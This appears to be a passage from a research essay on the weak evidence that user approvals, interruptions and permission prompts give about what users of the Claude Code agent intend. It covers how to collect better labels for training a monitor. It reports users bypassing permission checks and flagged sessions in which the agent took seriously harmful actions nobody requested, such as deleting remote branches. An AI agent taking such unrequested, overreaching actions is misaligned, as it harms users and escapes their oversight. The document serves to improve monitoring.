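Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. A high approval rate for prompts is unsurprising, since most of the actions are probably harmless. Plans also leave more to disagree about than single commands do, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that users read plans and approve prompts with little scrutiny.

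Bayes' rule shows how little a click is worth. Suppose that 1 percent of proposed actions are unwanted, and that users approve unwanted actions as often as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved dangerous commands, which was 86.4 percent of the time. To reach 97 percent overall, they must approve about 97.1 percent of the wanted ones. The probability that an approved action is unwanted is then:

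(0.01 × 0.864) / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.971) ≈ 0.009

An approval lowers the probability that an action is unwanted from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. A rejection raises it to about 4.5 percent, so the user would still have no real objection to most rejected actions. Real users may be more careful than the testers, but even if they caught half of the unwanted actions, an approval would only halve the risk.

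Some approvals involve no judgement. By June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. About 43 percent of active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run programs in languages such as Python without asking, which in practice permits almost anything. When such a rule lets a command through, the log records the command as allowed even though the user never saw it.

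Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. A language model graded the sessions, and users can welcome an action they did not request. Still, some of these users probably approved steps they would have refused if they had understood them.

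### Why users interrupt

Stopping an agent takes more effort than clicking "approve", so an interruption should be better evidence of what the user wants. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that users interrupt for several reasons. It used a language model to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by apparent cause. The table lists the most common causes, and the last column adds what each might imply for a step label.

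| Apparent reason for interrupting | Share | Was the step misaligned? |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Perhaps, but it may have been an honest mistake |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Only if it was doing something unwanted |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% | Usually not |
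| The user changed the requirements | 5% | No, judged by the original request |

At least 12 percent of interruptions, those in the third and fifth rows, therefore imply no fault in the step. Interruptions caused by changed requirements are the most misleading, because they can come straight after a step that did exactly what the user wanted at the time. For example, a user might ask for a blue button, watch the agent make one, and then decide on green.

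These reasons are themselves an outsider's guess, because the model inferred them from the session record and nobody asked the users why they had interrupted. Privacy rules also prevented Anthropic from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

An interruption also doesn't show which step was wrong. Anthropic counts interruptions per turn, the period from when the agent starts working until it stops, and a turn can contain many steps. A user who stops the agent at its tenth command may be objecting to the third. An undo shows more clearly which change the user rejected, but people also undo changes they had wanted until they saw the result.

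The meaning of users' behaviour changes with their experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 percent. Over roughly the same period, interruptions rise from 5 to about 9 percent of turns. Experienced users seem to watch the work and step in when necessary instead of checking each action. A dataset of approvals would therefore overrepresent beginners, and one of interruptions would overrepresent experts. In either dataset, an uninterrupted step may only mean that the user wasn't watching.

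### Asking at the time of the step

If clicks and interruptions are poor evidence, users can be asked directly. One objection is that their answers are unreliable too, because people forget what they meant, learn how the task ended, and revise what they wanted. In Sakai and colleagues' study, people judged documents for topics they had written themselves, and they reversed almost half of their rejections when they looked at disputed documents again.

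The objection holds when users are asked later. A user who discovers that a colleague has lost work may sincerely report having wanted only the local branches deleted, even if they had never thought about remote branches. The difficulty is partly that "what the user wanted" can refer to what they wanted when they made the request, when the agent took the step, or when the result was clear. The user's view just before the action is the one that matters for a monitor.

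Asking users what they intend just before the action keeps faulty memory and knowledge of the outcome from distorting their answers. Yan and colleagues similarly had phone users note their intentions as they switched between apps. Agents already ask such questions. When Claude Code stops on its own, it does so to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13 percent of cases and to offer a choice between approaches in 35 percent. Users' answers are probably better evidence of intent than their approvals, because the user has to choose between real alternatives.

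Users may learn of a risk they hadn't considered from a question like "Should I delete the remote branches too?", so they may form a preference on the spot. Too many questions would also make users go back to clicking through without reading. A researcher could limit both problems by asking about only a few steps per session and having users say what the agent should do next before seeing its proposal.

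Outside annotators could then label the same steps without seeing the users' answers. If they matched the users on 85 percent of 200 randomly chosen steps, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. But if users objected to only 5 percent of steps, the sample would contain about ten objections, too few to measure what share the annotators catch. The researcher would need to sample risky steps more heavily and correct for that when estimating the overall rate.

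Users know what they want, but they may not know that a command deletes files permanently or that a mailing list includes contractors. An annotator with technical knowledge can work out what the step would do, and the user can say whether that result is acceptable. In the old branches example, the annotator would point out that the command deletes remote branches, and the user would say whether to go ahead.
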